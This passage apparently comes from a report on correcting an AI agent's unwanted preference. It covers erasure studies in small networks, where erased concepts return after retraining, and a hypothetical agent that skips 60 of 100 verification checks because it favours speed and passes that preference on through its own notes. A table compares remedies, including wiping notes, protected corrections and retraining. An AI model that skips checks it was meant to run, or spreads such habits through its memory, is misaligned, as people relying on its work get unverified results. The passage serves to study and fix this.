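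One erasure method subtracts the weight change that would strengthen a concept. After its use, the erased concept returned in 83% of cases, after a median of 14 passes through the data. Another method runs the original training in reverse, and the concept returned in 46% of cases. Both methods had hardly changed the weights, so most of the structure that recognised the concept remained.

One possible explanation is that the erasure was so slight that almost any change could undo it. To test this, they compared two directions. Let $d_0$ be the change that would take the erased weights back to the original ones, and $d_f$ the change that the further training actually made. The share of the movement that lies along the line of the erasure is

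$$\frac{|d_f \cdot d_0|}{\|d_f\|\,\|d_0\|}.$$

For a concept that depends on four inputs, a random change would give about 0.42 on average. The measured averages for the method that subtracts a change in the weights were between 0.91 and 1.00, so the further training was mostly reversing the erasure. Kodama and colleagues suggest that concepts share parts of the network, so training that improves the remaining concepts also repairs the parts they share with the erased one.

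A third method didn't have this problem. It trains a new network to imitate the old one on everything except the unwanted concept, so the new network never builds the structure. The concept returned only when this network trained on that concept alone, not when it trained on the other concepts or even on all the concepts together.

Nobody knows whether large language models behave like these tiny networks. If they do, an ordinary update months later could bring the preference back, and the agent could write the notes again. The developer would need to repeat the empty-store test after every update, not only after the correction. A preference for speed is also less sharply defined than a combination of inputs, and none of these studies tried to train a model out of a preference. It may be easier to teach an agent to check its work than to make it forget an author, since the developer can reward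 the new behaviour directly without removing the old knowledge.

### The remedies in the speed example

The table shows the effect of each remedy on the agent that skips 60 checks per 100 tasks, under each of the three hypotheses about where its preference comes from. It assumes that the company finds every copy of the notes and nobody teaches the agent to hurry again. Where a cell has two numbers, the second is the result many sessions later.

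| What the company does | The notes carry the value | A weak tendency that notes strengthen | The weights carry the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wipes the notes, or deletes all those that favour speed | 5 | 12, then 60 | 60 |
| Wipes the notes and adds a protected correction | Below 1 | About 1 | About 13 |
| Wipes the notes and allows no new ones about how to work | 5 | 12 | 60 |
| Corrects the weights but keeps the notes | 60 | Between 5 and 60 | Between 5 and 60 |
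| Corrects the weights, then wipes the notes | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Correcting the weights without changing the notes could fail in every column. Under the third hypothesis, the line about speed had no effect on the old model, which would have hurried anyway. The corrected model no longer has that preference, so it may read the line as an instruction and start to hurry.

Wiping all the notes and deleting only the ones about speed look the same in the table, but selective deletion keeps any good lessons about checking, which may slow or prevent the climb from 12 back to 60. A wipe is more reliable if the company can't tell which notes are responsible, or if the software doesn't record what each note was written from.

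For most companies, it makes sense to delete the old notes and add a protected correction straight away, because this is cheap and gives the best result short of training under all three hypotheses. The correction hides the cause, but the company can still find it by running the test for return on a copy without the correction. If the copy's rate stays at about 5 per 100 tasks, the correction is only a precaution. If the rate climbs, the agent depends on the correction, and someone should make sure it survives every software change. Retraining is worth its cost mainly when the copy's rate is far above 5 from the first session and 13 mistakes per 100 tasks is still too many.
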